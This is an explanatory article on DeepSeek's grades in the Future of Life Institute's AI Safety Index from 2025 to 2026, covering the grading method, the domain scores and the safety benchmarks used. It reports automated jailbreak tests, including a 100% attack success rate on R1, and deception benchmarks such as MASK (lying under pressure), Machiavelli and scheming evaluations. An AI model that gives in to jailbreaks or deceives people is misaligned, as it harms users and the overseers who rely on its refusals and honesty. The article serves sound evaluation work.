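# DeepSeek's Grades in the 2025 AI Safety Index

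## How the Index grades a company, and why DeepSeek was added

The AI Safety Index grades the companies that build the most capable AI systems on how they handle the risks of their models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, publishes it about twice a year. FLI gathers evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. The first edition came out in December 2024, and FLI added the Chinese company DeepSeek in the second.

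DeepSeek has received three overall grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In July 2025, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it an F, with a score of 0.37. The December edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), raised it to a D (1.02). In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) lowered it back to an F (0.47). The letters follow the US school scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A D is a low but passing grade on that scale. FLI's July 2026 summary likewise counts only the companies with an F as failing, although two others had a D-.

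### FLI, DeepSeek and the choice of companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, mainly advanced AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their largest systems for six months. It also wants regulation. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, wrote on the web page for the July 2025 *AI Safety Index* results that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for legally binding safety standards like those for medicine, food and airplanes.

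The Index is part of that effort. FLI writes in its two-page summary of the same edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), that competition can push companies to put profit ahead of safety, and it hopes regular public reviews will improve the incentives. Low grades help FLI's case. FLI does not assign the grades, but it chooses the companies, the indicators and the reviewers.

DeepSeek is a for-profit company led by chief executive Liang Wenfeng. It became widely known outside China in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest reasoning models, and let anyone download R1. R1 was the model FLI assessed in July 2025.

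The Future of Life Institute (FLI) picks companies by how well their flagship models perform on public benchmarks, and it considers only companies that have deployed such a model. This excluded Safe Superintelligence Inc., which aims to build very advanced AI but had released nothing. FLI added DeepSeek because of its technical achievements in training models efficiently and its growing influence in the Chinese AI industry. FLI also wanted the Index to represent leading developers worldwide, and until then Zhipu AI had been the only Chinese company in it. None of these reasons concerns safety. DeepSeek did not have to agree to be included, since FLI grades companies whether or not they cooperate.

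### Collecting the evidence

FLI collected the evidence for the July 2025 edition between 24 March and 24 June. Most of it came from public research papers, company policies, blog posts, interviews with executives, and model cards, the reports many developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests it went through. FLI also used news reports and results from outside safety benchmarks. Where it could, it preferred a company's own documents to second-hand accounts.

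Little public information exists about some practices, so FLI also emailed the companies a survey of 34 questions on 28 May, with answers due by 17 June. Fifteen concerned whistleblowing. Others covered testing by outsiders before a model's release and how companies use new models internally. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied. DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not.

Not replying to the survey put a company at a disadvantage, because the reviewers had less information about it and also graded companies on whether they replied. The disadvantage cannot have been very large, though, since Anthropic also didn't reply and still got an A- for information sharing, the best grade in that domain.

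FLI then arranged everything in grading sheets, which are tables that compare the companies side by side on 33 indicators. For each indicator, the sheets give a definition, the reason for including it, and what FLI found on each company, with links to the sources. The indicators are grouped into six domains, and each domain gets its own grade.

| Domain | Indicators, July 2025 | What the reviewers judge |
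|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether the company tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test it too |
| Current harms | 8 | How the model does on safety benchmarks and under attack, along with watermarking and user privacy |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's published plan for handling severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
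| Governance and accountability | 5 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers, and lobbying on AI rules |
| Information sharing | 6 | Openness about how models should behave, about incidents and about extreme risks |

### What the indicators measure

Much of the risk assessment domain concerns dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or solving problems in laboratory work with viruses. Testers often prefer a version of the model without its safety training, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

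A dangerous model can look harmless if it gets too few attempts at a task or lacks the right software tools. In its hacking exercises, Anthropic reported whether the model solved a task at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12. One indicator therefore covers only how openly a company describes its testing method.

Another indicator covers uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic ran the only one in the July 2025 evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other participants could also use a Claude model without safeguards.

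A safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for, what results it would consider too dangerous, and what it would do next, which may include stopping development. FLI took its analysis of these documents from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. SaferAI looks for paired thresholds: once a model's measured abilities pass a set level, the company's protections must already have reached a corresponding level. It expects numbers, but most companies offer descriptions. SaferAI grades strictly, and the highest score, for Anthropic's framework, was 36%.

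A company's grade in the current harms domain depends heavily on how it releases its models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI published theirs, which makes their models open-weight.

With open weights, a hospital or a law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending any data to the developer, and researchers can examine it in detail. But anyone can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall copies. FLI's sheets list the release of open weights as a weakness under the protection of safeguards, and as a strength under both user privacy and support for outside safety research.

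A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. It takes less work than retraining and can also succeed against closed models. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak succeeds. For one of the tests in the grading sheets, researchers at the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and attacked several companies' models with automated jailbreaks. With 50 requests, each success moves the rate by two percentage points, so the test can separate a very weak model from a strong one but can't reliably detect small differences.

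### From evidence to a letter

FLI sent the sheets and survey answers to six volunteer reviewers on 24 June, and they had until 9 July to grade. Four are professors who work on machine learning or computer science: Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Tegan Maharaj at HEC Montréal, Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at the University of Montreal. Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative, also at Berkeley. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

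FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but they are not a cross-section of opinion in the field. Krueger's research aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and Russell said of the results that companies are building systems "over which we will inevitably lose control". Such views probably matter most in the existential safety domain, where reviewers have to judge whether a plan for a future technology would work. They should matter much less when the evidence is a benchmark score.

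Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They graded each company from A+ to F against a written standard rather than against the other companies, so in principle all of them could pass or all could fail. For an A in safety frameworks, a company's framework must virtually guarantee that catastrophes will not happen. An F in risk assessment means "No credible basis for detecting dangerous capabilities". In safety frameworks, an F covers both documents that inspire very little confidence and cases where "no framework exists", so a company with a nearly worthless framework can get the same grade as a company with none.

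Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. One gave the most weight to how frameworks assign authority and handle risks, reasoning that understanding a risk does little good if nobody has the power to act on it. The Future of Life Institute accepts that this freedom may make the grades less consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers often cannot tell which indicator lowered a domain score.

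The rest is arithmetic. FLI converts the letters to points and averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score. It then averages the six domain scores, each with the same weight, to get the overall score:

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

Anthropic's six domain scores in July 2025 were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7. Their average, 2.64, earned a C+, the best overall grade of that edition. The published results are consistent with giving each company the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches. The lowest passing grade, a D-, is worth 0.7, so an overall score below 0.7 is an F.

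The six domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators. The safety frameworks domain has four and current harms has eight, so if reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain equally, one in safety frameworks counts twice as much as one in current harms. All four safety frameworks indicators concern a single document, so a company that has not published it gets nothing for a sixth of its overall score.

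The averages also rest on few reviewers. FLI's account of its method omits how many graded each domain, but scores such as 0.67 and 0.23 in existential safety are consistent with three graders, or with six. With three graders, one reviewer who raised a company's grade by a full letter would raise its domain score by a third of a point and its overall score by about 0.06. That could change the grade of a company near a boundary, but it is far too little to raise DeepSeek's 0.37 to a pass.

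### Poor practice or poor disclosure

The method's most serious weakness is that companies decide what to publish. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that this makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor implementation". A developer that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing about the tests would look the same in the grading sheets as one that does no testing.

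For the whistleblowing indicators, FLI scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, and gave a zero wherever it found no information. A company with an excellent policy that only its employees can read would get the same zeros as a company with no policy.

The method can also overrate a company. FLI cannot check what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are true, so a developer that overstates its precautions may get more credit than it deserves. Overall, the method seems likely to be hardest on companies that disclose little, and FLI concedes that it may particularly disadvantage Chinese companies.

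FLI tried to limit the problem by choosing indicators for which public evidence exists. As a result, the Index leaves out some important practices. For example, it doesn't cover how well a company protects its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The survey was supposed to fill other gaps, but only three of the seven companies replied, so it filled only some. FLI advises readers to treat the grades as one input among many.

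The problem is severe in safety frameworks and information sharing, where publication is a large part of what reviewers grade. Of the six domains, it is mildest in current harms, where five of the eight indicators come from tests that outsiders designed. Researchers can run such tests on an open-weight model like R1 without the developer's help.

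## July 2025: an F in the first grading

DeepSeek received an F in July 2025, the lowest of the seven grades. It scored zero in four of the six domains and did poorly in the other two. The table compares it with Zhipu AI, the other Chinese company in that edition; Meta, which had also released the weights of its best model; and Anthropic, which came first.

| Domain | DeepSeek | Zhipu AI | Meta | Anthropic |
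|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 (F) | 0.35 (F) | 1.0 (D) | 2.5 (C+) |
| Current harms | 0.85 (D-) | 1.0 (D) | 1.65 (D+) | 2.8 (B-) |
| Safety frameworks | 0 (F) | 0 (F) | 1.5 (D+) | 2.15 (C) |
| Existential safety | 0 (F) | 0 (F) | 0.33 (F) | 1.0 (D) |
| Governance and accountability | 1.35 (D+) | 1.35 (D+) | 0.85 (D-) | 3.7 (A-) |
| Information sharing | 0 (F) | 1.0 (D) | 1.0 (D) | 3.7 (A-) |
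| Overall | 0.37 (F) | 0.62 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 2.64 (C+) |

DeepSeek's six scores add up to 2.20, which gives the overall score:

(0 + 0.85 + 0 + 0 + 1.35 + 0) ÷ 6 = 2.20 ÷ 6 = 0.37

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two different grades for DeepSeek in current harms. The report's summary table lists a D, while the current harms chapter and FLI's web page list a D-. DeepSeek's score of 0.85 is exactly halfway between the two grades, but Meta got a D- for the same score in governance, so the D is probably a mistake. The discrepancy doesn't affect DeepSeek's overall score.

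Publishing a safety framework would have lifted DeepSeek above an F only if the framework had been among the best. A framework like Meta's, which scored 1.5, would have brought DeepSeek's total to 3.70 points and its average to 0.62, still an F. One like OpenAI's, which scored 2.0, would have brought the average to exactly 0.70, the lowest possible D-. Only Anthropic's framework scored higher than OpenAI's.

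### The four zeros

FLI found no safety evaluations in DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1. DeepSeek had reported no tests in any of the four areas FLI checked: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, and scheming, in which a model deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. FLI also found no testing by outsiders before R1's release and no bug bounty, a reward for people who report ways to make a model misbehave.

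Anthropic's model card for Claude 4 ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on severe risks. But a company could score above zero in risk assessment with much less. Zhipu AI got 0.35 with one page on safety evaluations in its technical report. Meta got 1.0 with about a page on severe risks, where it reported tests by experts on weapons and cyberattacks but gave no figures and hardly any details. xAI had no model card for Grok 3 and got a zero, like DeepSeek.

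The lack of tests matters more for an open-weight model. FLI recommends testing for biological risks on a version of the model given extra training for the task, especially if the company plans to release the weights, because users could then do the same training. Chinese rules require public AI services to pass a security assessment, but the reviewers had no results to grade.

DeepSeek got an automatic F for safety frameworks because it had not published a framework. SaferAI scored the other companies' frameworks on 66 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it sets limits on them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for them. Anthropic got 36%, OpenAI 34%, Meta 26%, Google DeepMind 22% and xAI 19%. All five got 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept, and close to 0% for open-ended searches for unknown risks.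 Meta did much better on some other criteria, including 90% for its policy of halting development if it can't put the necessary safeguards in place.

The reviewers were more lenient than these percentages suggest. xAI's framework was a draft of about 2,000 words, yet it earned a D+ (1.5), the same as Meta's. A short draft therefore added 0.25 points to the overall score. Zhipu AI had promised a framework at the AI summit in Seoul, but it got a zero, as DeepSeek did. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework and DeepSeek still had not, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

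No company did well in existential safety. FLI searched DeepSeek's website, technical papers and public statements, and found no strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and no plan for monitoring the models DeepSeek uses internally. It also counted research publications relevant to extreme risks: 32 from Anthropic, 28 from Google DeepMind, 12 from OpenAI, 6 from Meta, and none from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. DeepSeek's open weights, which outside safety researchers can study, counted in its favour, but not enough to lift its score above zero. The zero didn't put DeepSeek far behind, because even Anthropic's D added only 0.17 to its overall score.

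DeepSeek gives its models away, but it received a zero for information sharing because the domain covers other kinds of openness. The company had not replied to the survey and had no detailed document on how its models should behave. It also kept secret the system prompt of its own chat service, which is the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

FLI also found that DeepSeek and its leaders do not discuss extreme risks from AI in public. Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public about anything, and FLI cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so the silence may not be entirely the company's choice. Zhipu AI disclosed just as little about its system prompts and intended behaviour, but it scored 1.0. Zhipu had answered the survey, and its chief executive had signed a statement warning of catastrophic risks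 from AI. These two facts probably explain most of the difference between the companies' scores.

### How R1 did in safety tests

For current harms, the reviewers had R1's results from four of the five outside tests that FLI used. The fifth was a contest in which people tried to manipulate AI agents, and its organisers had no results for R1.

R1 did worst in the test Cisco published in January 2025, which used 50 HarmBench requests and automated jailbreaks. The researchers used software to detect refusals and also checked the jailbreaks by hand. They ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, to make the results easier to reproduce. The test cost less than $50.

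The jailbreaks worked on all 50 requests with R1, compared with 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*.

R1 was clearly much easier to break than o1-preview or Claude. The difference between R1 and Llama was two requests out of 50, too small to show that R1 was the easier of the two to break. The comparison was also out of date by July, because the four US companies in Cisco's test had all released newer flagship models. FLI graded Anthropic, for example, mainly on Claude 4 Opus.

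Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), may have damaged R1's safeguards. Its test can't establish this because it compared finished models, not training methods. The most resistant model, o1-preview, was also a reasoning model. DeepSeek may instead have put less work into safety training. Cisco sells a product that tests models in a similar way, so it had some commercial interest in an alarming result. But the US standards agency NIST later reported that a government evaluation had also found security shortcomings in R1 and two other DeepSeek models.

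Three broader benchmarks gave a milder picture.

| Company | HELM Safety | HarmBench part of HELM | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Current harms score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| xAI | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
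| Zhipu AI | No result | No result | No result | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing tests into one score from 0 to 1, where higher means safer. One test has multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, and another has 100 plainly harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb. A third uses testers' attempts to draw out harmful answers. A fourth checks that a model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones that sound bad, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The fifth is HarmBench. Two language models judge the answers in every test except the multiple-choice one.

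R1 scored 0.95 or more on four of the five tests, and 0.47 on HarmBench. That test accounts for nearly all the gap between R1's overall 0.87 and Claude 4 Opus's 0.97. The HarmBench part of HELM Safety seems to consist of plain requests, since Kaiyom and colleagues ran a separate version with automated jailbreaks, on which nine models scored 26% worse on average. If so, R1 often gave harmful answers even without a jailbreak. Kaiyom and colleagues also warned that their tests don't cover all risks and can't show that a model is safe.

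AIR-Bench covers a wider range of requests. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes 314 categories of risk from 16 company policies and eight sets of government rules in the EU, the US and China. Language models drafted prompts for each category, and human experts revised them. The final set has 5,694 prompts, and a model's score is the share it refuses.

R1 refused 53% of the prompts, about as many as xAI's Grok 3 (51%). It did worst on system and operational risks, which include cybersecurity, refusing 28% compared with Grok 3's 37%. In the other three areas, R1 refused more than Grok 3, sometimes only slightly. Refusing is not always the better answer, so the 47% that R1 did not refuse can't all count as serious failures. One of the prompts that Zeng and colleagues describe asks the model to decide whether a bank customer should get a $50,000 loan, and they accept that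 a model that refuses everything may be too cautious.

R1 scored 0.62 on TrustLLM, which covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and ethics as well as safety. It was level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and just ahead of OpenAI's o3, and it had the best truthfulness score of the seven models. But all seven had totals between 0.60 and 0.64, so the reviewers could learn little from the benchmark about which models were safer.

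R1 and Grok 3 performed about equally on all three benchmarks, yet xAI scored 1.5 for current harms and DeepSeek only 0.85. This is probably because Cisco's test did not include Grok, and because DeepSeek released R1's weights while xAI kept Grok 3's private. Zhipu AI's 1.0 is harder to explain, since it had released its weights too. Of the five outside tests, only TrustLLM had a result for Zhipu AI's model, so DeepSeek may have scored lower partly because researchers had tested R1 more and published bad results.

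The reviewers singled out DeepSeek for its high failure rates under attack. They also criticised DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI for releasing their models' weights, and FLI found nothing in R1 that would make its safeguards harder to remove. But the reviewers gave the three companies credit for the privacy that people get by running a model themselves. Users of DeepSeek's own chat service didn't get this privacy, because DeepSeek trained on their conversations by default, as did every other company in the Index except Anthropic.

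### A D+ for governance

DeepSeek's highest grade was in governance and accountability, where its D+ (1.35) put it ahead of Google DeepMind's D (1.0) and Meta's D- (0.85). Little in the evidence suggests that DeepSeek was better governed than either company. It is an ordinary for-profit company, and FLI found no public whistleblowing policy, so it got 0 on all 29 items in FLI's analysis of those policies. In the same analysis, Google DeepMind averaged 1.54 out of 10 and Meta 2.44.

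The reviewers lowered Google DeepMind's and Meta's grades for lobbying against AI safety legislation, including the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill with safety requirements for AI developers. They also considered how the companies had treated employees. FLI's evidence on Google included a wrongful dismissal lawsuit by a manager who had challenged one of the company's papers on AI chip design. Google called the matter an academic dispute. The evidence on Meta included a 2024 ruling by a US labour judge that the secrecy terms in the company's severance agreements, which affected more than 7,000 laid-off employees, were unlawfully broad.

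FLI found no lobbying by DeepSeek and no cases of retaliation. There may have been none, but FLI would have been less likely to find them at DeepSeek than at Google or Meta. The lobbying indicator covers only European and American laws, which DeepSeek had less reason to lobby on. The evidence on retaliation covered all of Google and Meta, which are much larger and older than DeepSeek and under constant scrutiny from journalists, courts and shareholders.

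It seems likely that DeepSeek scored higher because outsiders knew so little about it. This is an inference, since the individual grades and the reasons for them are mostly confidential. Zhipu AI's result supports it. FLI had almost no governance evidence on either Chinese company, and both scored 1.35 in that domain. The same lack of evidence counted against DeepSeek in the domains where it got a zero. Governance supplied 1.35 of DeepSeek's 2.20 points, more than half of its overall score.

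### Recommendations to DeepSeek

FLI gave each company examples of how to raise its grades with "relatively modest effort". It had three for DeepSeek:

- fix R1's "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release
- do more to assess risks, and publish the evaluations in future model cards
- develop and publish a comprehensive safety framework

If DeepSeek had matched Meta in risk assessment and safety frameworks, its overall score would have been 0.78, a D-. Better resistance to jailbreaks would probably have helped less, since matching Meta's 1.65 in current harms alone would have raised its overall score only to 0.50, still an F.

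## December 2025: a D, and the return to a failing grade in July 2026

DeepSeek's grade rose from an F to a D in December 2025, but not because of a safer model, since the reviewers graded R1 in both 2025 editions. By July 2026, DeepSeek had an F again.

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 (F) | 1.00 (D) | F |
| Current harms | 0.85 (D-) | 1.67 (D+) | D- |
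| Safety frameworks | 0 (F) | 0.55 (F) | F |
| Existential safety | 0 (F) | 0 (F) | F |
| Governance and accountability | 1.35 (D+) | 1.14 (D) | F |
| Information sharing | 0 (F) | 1.74 (C-) | D- |
| Overall | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

For July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published only letters for the domains. The December letters alone would suggest an average of about 0.83. The numerical scores in FLI's full report give the published result:

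(1.00 + 1.67 + 0.55 + 0 + 1.14 + 1.74) ÷ 6 = 6.10 ÷ 6 = 1.02

Half of the difference comes from safety frameworks, where DeepSeek's 0.55 was too low for a D- but still counted towards the average.

DeepSeek only just earned its D. It was one of five companies with nearly equal scores: xAI (1.17), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (1.12), Meta (1.10), DeepSeek (1.02), and Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company new to the Index (0.98). If one of five reviewers in a single domain had graded DeepSeek a full letter lower, its score would also have been 0.98, a D-. The order within this group therefore means little. The three leading companies scored much higher, with Google DeepMind in third place at 2.08.

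### What FLI changed in the method

The December edition had 35 indicators, two more than the July edition. In the current harms category, FLI dropped two tests of how well models withstand attacks, including Cisco's, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit.

The information sharing domain grew from six indicators to ten. Three of the new indicators record whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments from the Seoul summit, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. FLI issued that statement, so it now grades companies partly on whether they support its own campaign. The fourth, on lobbying, came from the governance domain.

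The panel grew from six reviewers to eight with the addition of Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. FLI also added summaries of Chinese regulation to the grading sheets so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by US and UK norms.

The two Chinese companies graded in both editions gained the most. Compared with FLI's July scores, DeepSeek rose by 0.65 and Z.ai by 0.50. The next largest gain was Google DeepMind's 0.32, while Anthropic and Meta barely moved and xAI fell slightly. This suggests that the new summaries, or a reviewer who knew the Chinese companies better, helped both. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers only two companies and Z.ai had also disclosed more about its practices.

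### Risk assessment: a D with no evidence

DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 1.00 in risk assessment is the hardest to explain. FLI's December sheets mark all six indicators "Not Mentioned" for R1. The written standard for an F is "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", while a D requires at least fragmented assessments. By that standard, DeepSeek should have received another F.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in *Nature*, with accompanying material on the model's safety. The paper may have contributed to DeepSeek's D, but it is probably not the main reason. It came out well before FLI stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, so reviewers may have known about it, but FLI did not list it in the sheets for risk assessment or current harms. Alibaba Cloud, which had no part in the paper, also got exactly 1.00 in risk assessment with an equally empty column.

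Chinese law doesn't explain the D well either. In the same sheets, FLI told reviewers that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the risks of the most advanced models or specifies how to assess them.

The two new reviewers are unlikely to account for the whole rise. The published scores in this domain are possible with four or more graders, but not with three. If all the other graders had given DeepSeek an F, the new reviewers would have had to average at least a C to produce a score of 1.00. It seems more likely that some of the original reviewers also gave DeepSeek a higher grade than the evidence in the sheets supported.

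### Current harms: a different set of tests

R1's results on the benchmarks that FLI kept had not improved. Its HELM Safety and TrustLLM scores were the same as in July. Its AIR-Bench score fell from 0.53 to 0.48, although the result in its weakest area had not changed. The December figure is the plain average of the four areas, so the drop may only reflect a different way of averaging.

Dropping Cisco's test probably helped DeepSeek, because jailbreaks had worked on all 50 requests in it. FLI dropped the test because researchers had no procedure for repeating it on newly released models. But that didn't justify ignoring the result for R1, because R1 was still the model under review.

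The replacement, from the Center for AI Safety, combines six tests. FLI presents the results so that lower numbers are better.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attacks on AI agents | 90.1 | 40.0 (Anthropic) | 90.6 (Google DeepMind) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answering hazardous questions about viruses | 100 | 31.5 (Anthropic) | 100 (five companies) |
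| Humanity's Last Exam | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy | 73.0 | 50.0 (OpenAI) | 89.6 (Alibaba Cloud) |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 42.7 | 3.9 (Anthropic) | 50.3 (Meta) |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 56.0 (DeepSeek) | 83.9 (Google DeepMind) |
| TextQuests | Harmful behaviour in text adventures | 15.4 | 13.1 (Meta) | 30.4 (xAI) |
| Average | | 62.9 | 38.8 (Anthropic) | 71.3 (Alibaba Cloud) |

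R1 had the fourth-best average of the eight models, but it did well in the two game tests and very badly in the two that most resemble misuse by real people. It apparently refused none of the hazardous virology questions, and when working as an agent it was almost as easy to attack as the worst model. The average gives a text adventure the same weight as help with a dangerous virus. A reviewer who looked mainly at the average would have thought R1 fairly ordinary, whereas Cisco's test had made it look uniquely weak.

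The reviewers also praised the Chinese companies for watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. A 2025 national standard made such labels compulsory in China. FLI cited this legal requirement as its evidence for DeepSeek, but cited no test showing that the company's labels work.

These two changes probably explain much of the rise from 0.85 to 1.67, which put DeepSeek close behind OpenAI's 1.77 in this domain. The scores are consistent with a panel of only three graders, so one generous grader could also have made a large difference.

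### Information sharing and the other domains

Information sharing contributed most to DeepSeek's rise. DeepSeek's score in that domain rose from 0 to 1.74, which added 0.29 to its overall score, nearly half of the total gain.

In December, FLI reported that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI, and that the company had contributed to standards for managing them. In July 2025, it had found the company silent on these risks. The reviewers commended the work on standards and also gave weight to Chinese rules that require companies to report incidents.

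The three indicators on voluntary commitments probably didn't help DeepSeek much, since FLI was still urging it to consider signing the EU code and to join international voluntary efforts. The lobbying indicator may have helped more, because the reviewers marked OpenAI and Meta down for opposing AI legislation, and in July FLI had found no lobbying by DeepSeek. It is impossible to work out from the published grades how much of the 1.74 came from the company's own conduct and how much from the new indicators and legal duties.

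Moving the lobbying indicator may also explain why DeepSeek's governance score fell from 1.35 to 1.14, since the move removed an advantage DeepSeek had over companies that lobby. Z.ai's governance score fell too, while Meta's and Google DeepMind's rose. Google DeepMind's score may also have risen because it shared details of its whistleblowing policy, but Meta had not answered the survey, so the move plausibly explains at least part of Meta's gain.

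DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both scored 0.55 for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. An average above zero means at least one reviewer gave each of them more than an F. The new sheets described a voluntary Chinese standard for managing AI risks, and reviewers may have given some credit for it. Z.ai had no framework either but scored 0.88, partly because the reviewers recognised its investment in a safety team.

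DeepSeek got another zero in existential safety because FLI again found no public strategy. Two reviewers also questioned whether companies should get credit in this domain for releasing the weights of their most capable models, because they thought such releases might do more harm than good.

### FLI's advice to DeepSeek

FLI repeated its July advice that DeepSeek publish a safety framework and model evaluations. It now also asked the company to start a bug bounty, set up a whistleblowing policy, and improve its benchmark results in almost every area, including fairness and content safety.

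The December 2025 index omitted the July 2025 advice to fix R1's weakness to jailbreaks, as well as the test that advice was based on. Nothing in the December results suggests that DeepSeek had fixed the problem.

FLI also asked DeepSeek to complete the company survey, which it had again not answered. FLI had sent the questions on 13 October and asked for replies by the end of the month. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai replied, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not answered the previous survey, so DeepSeek's failure to reply was becoming less typical.

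### July 2026: back to an F

The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The panel had seven reviewers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had joined. Three companies failed: xAI with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47, and the French company Mistral, new to the Index, with 0.33. DeepSeek's score had fallen by 0.55 since December, the largest drop of any company and slightly larger than xAI's.

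DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the 11 April 2026 ranking that FLI used to choose companies for this edition. FLI kept it in the index for "one additional iteration" because of its continued investment in very advanced AI. DeepSeek then released V4, which FLI graded instead of R1.

DeepSeek lost about 0.7 to 1.0 points each in current harms and information sharing, and at least 0.3 in risk assessment and 0.4 in governance. Its overall score of 0.47 corresponds to a total of about 2.8 points across the six domains. Its two D- grades can account for at most 2.0 of these, so it must have received some credit in the domains it failed.

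The fall in DeepSeek's current harms grade may partly reflect the new model. FLI reported that DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse on the safety benchmarks than the other companies. FLI had also added two indicators to the domain, covering serious incidents and military use. US officials have alleged that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud support the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny. These allegations probably had little effect on DeepSeek's grade, since the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

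The drop in risk assessment looks more like a change in the grading. V4's entries for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking were "Not Mentioned", as R1's had been. That record earned DeepSeek a D in December and an F in July, though the F fits the written standard better. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also dropped to an F in this domain. FLI had kept its summaries of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng was still on the panel, so neither can explain why the three companies lost the credit they had received seven months earlier.

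The governance grade depends heavily on how reviewers treat missing evidence. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. Governance had been DeepSeek's best domain in July 2025, although there was hardly any evidence then either.

The reviewers also seem to have become less willing to reward companies for following the law. In December they had praised practices that Chinese regulation requires. In July 2026, FLI wrote that DeepSeek's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It urged the company to do its own safety research, and repeated a criticism that leaving safety entirely to the government is "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. FLI gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud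 the same advice in the same words.

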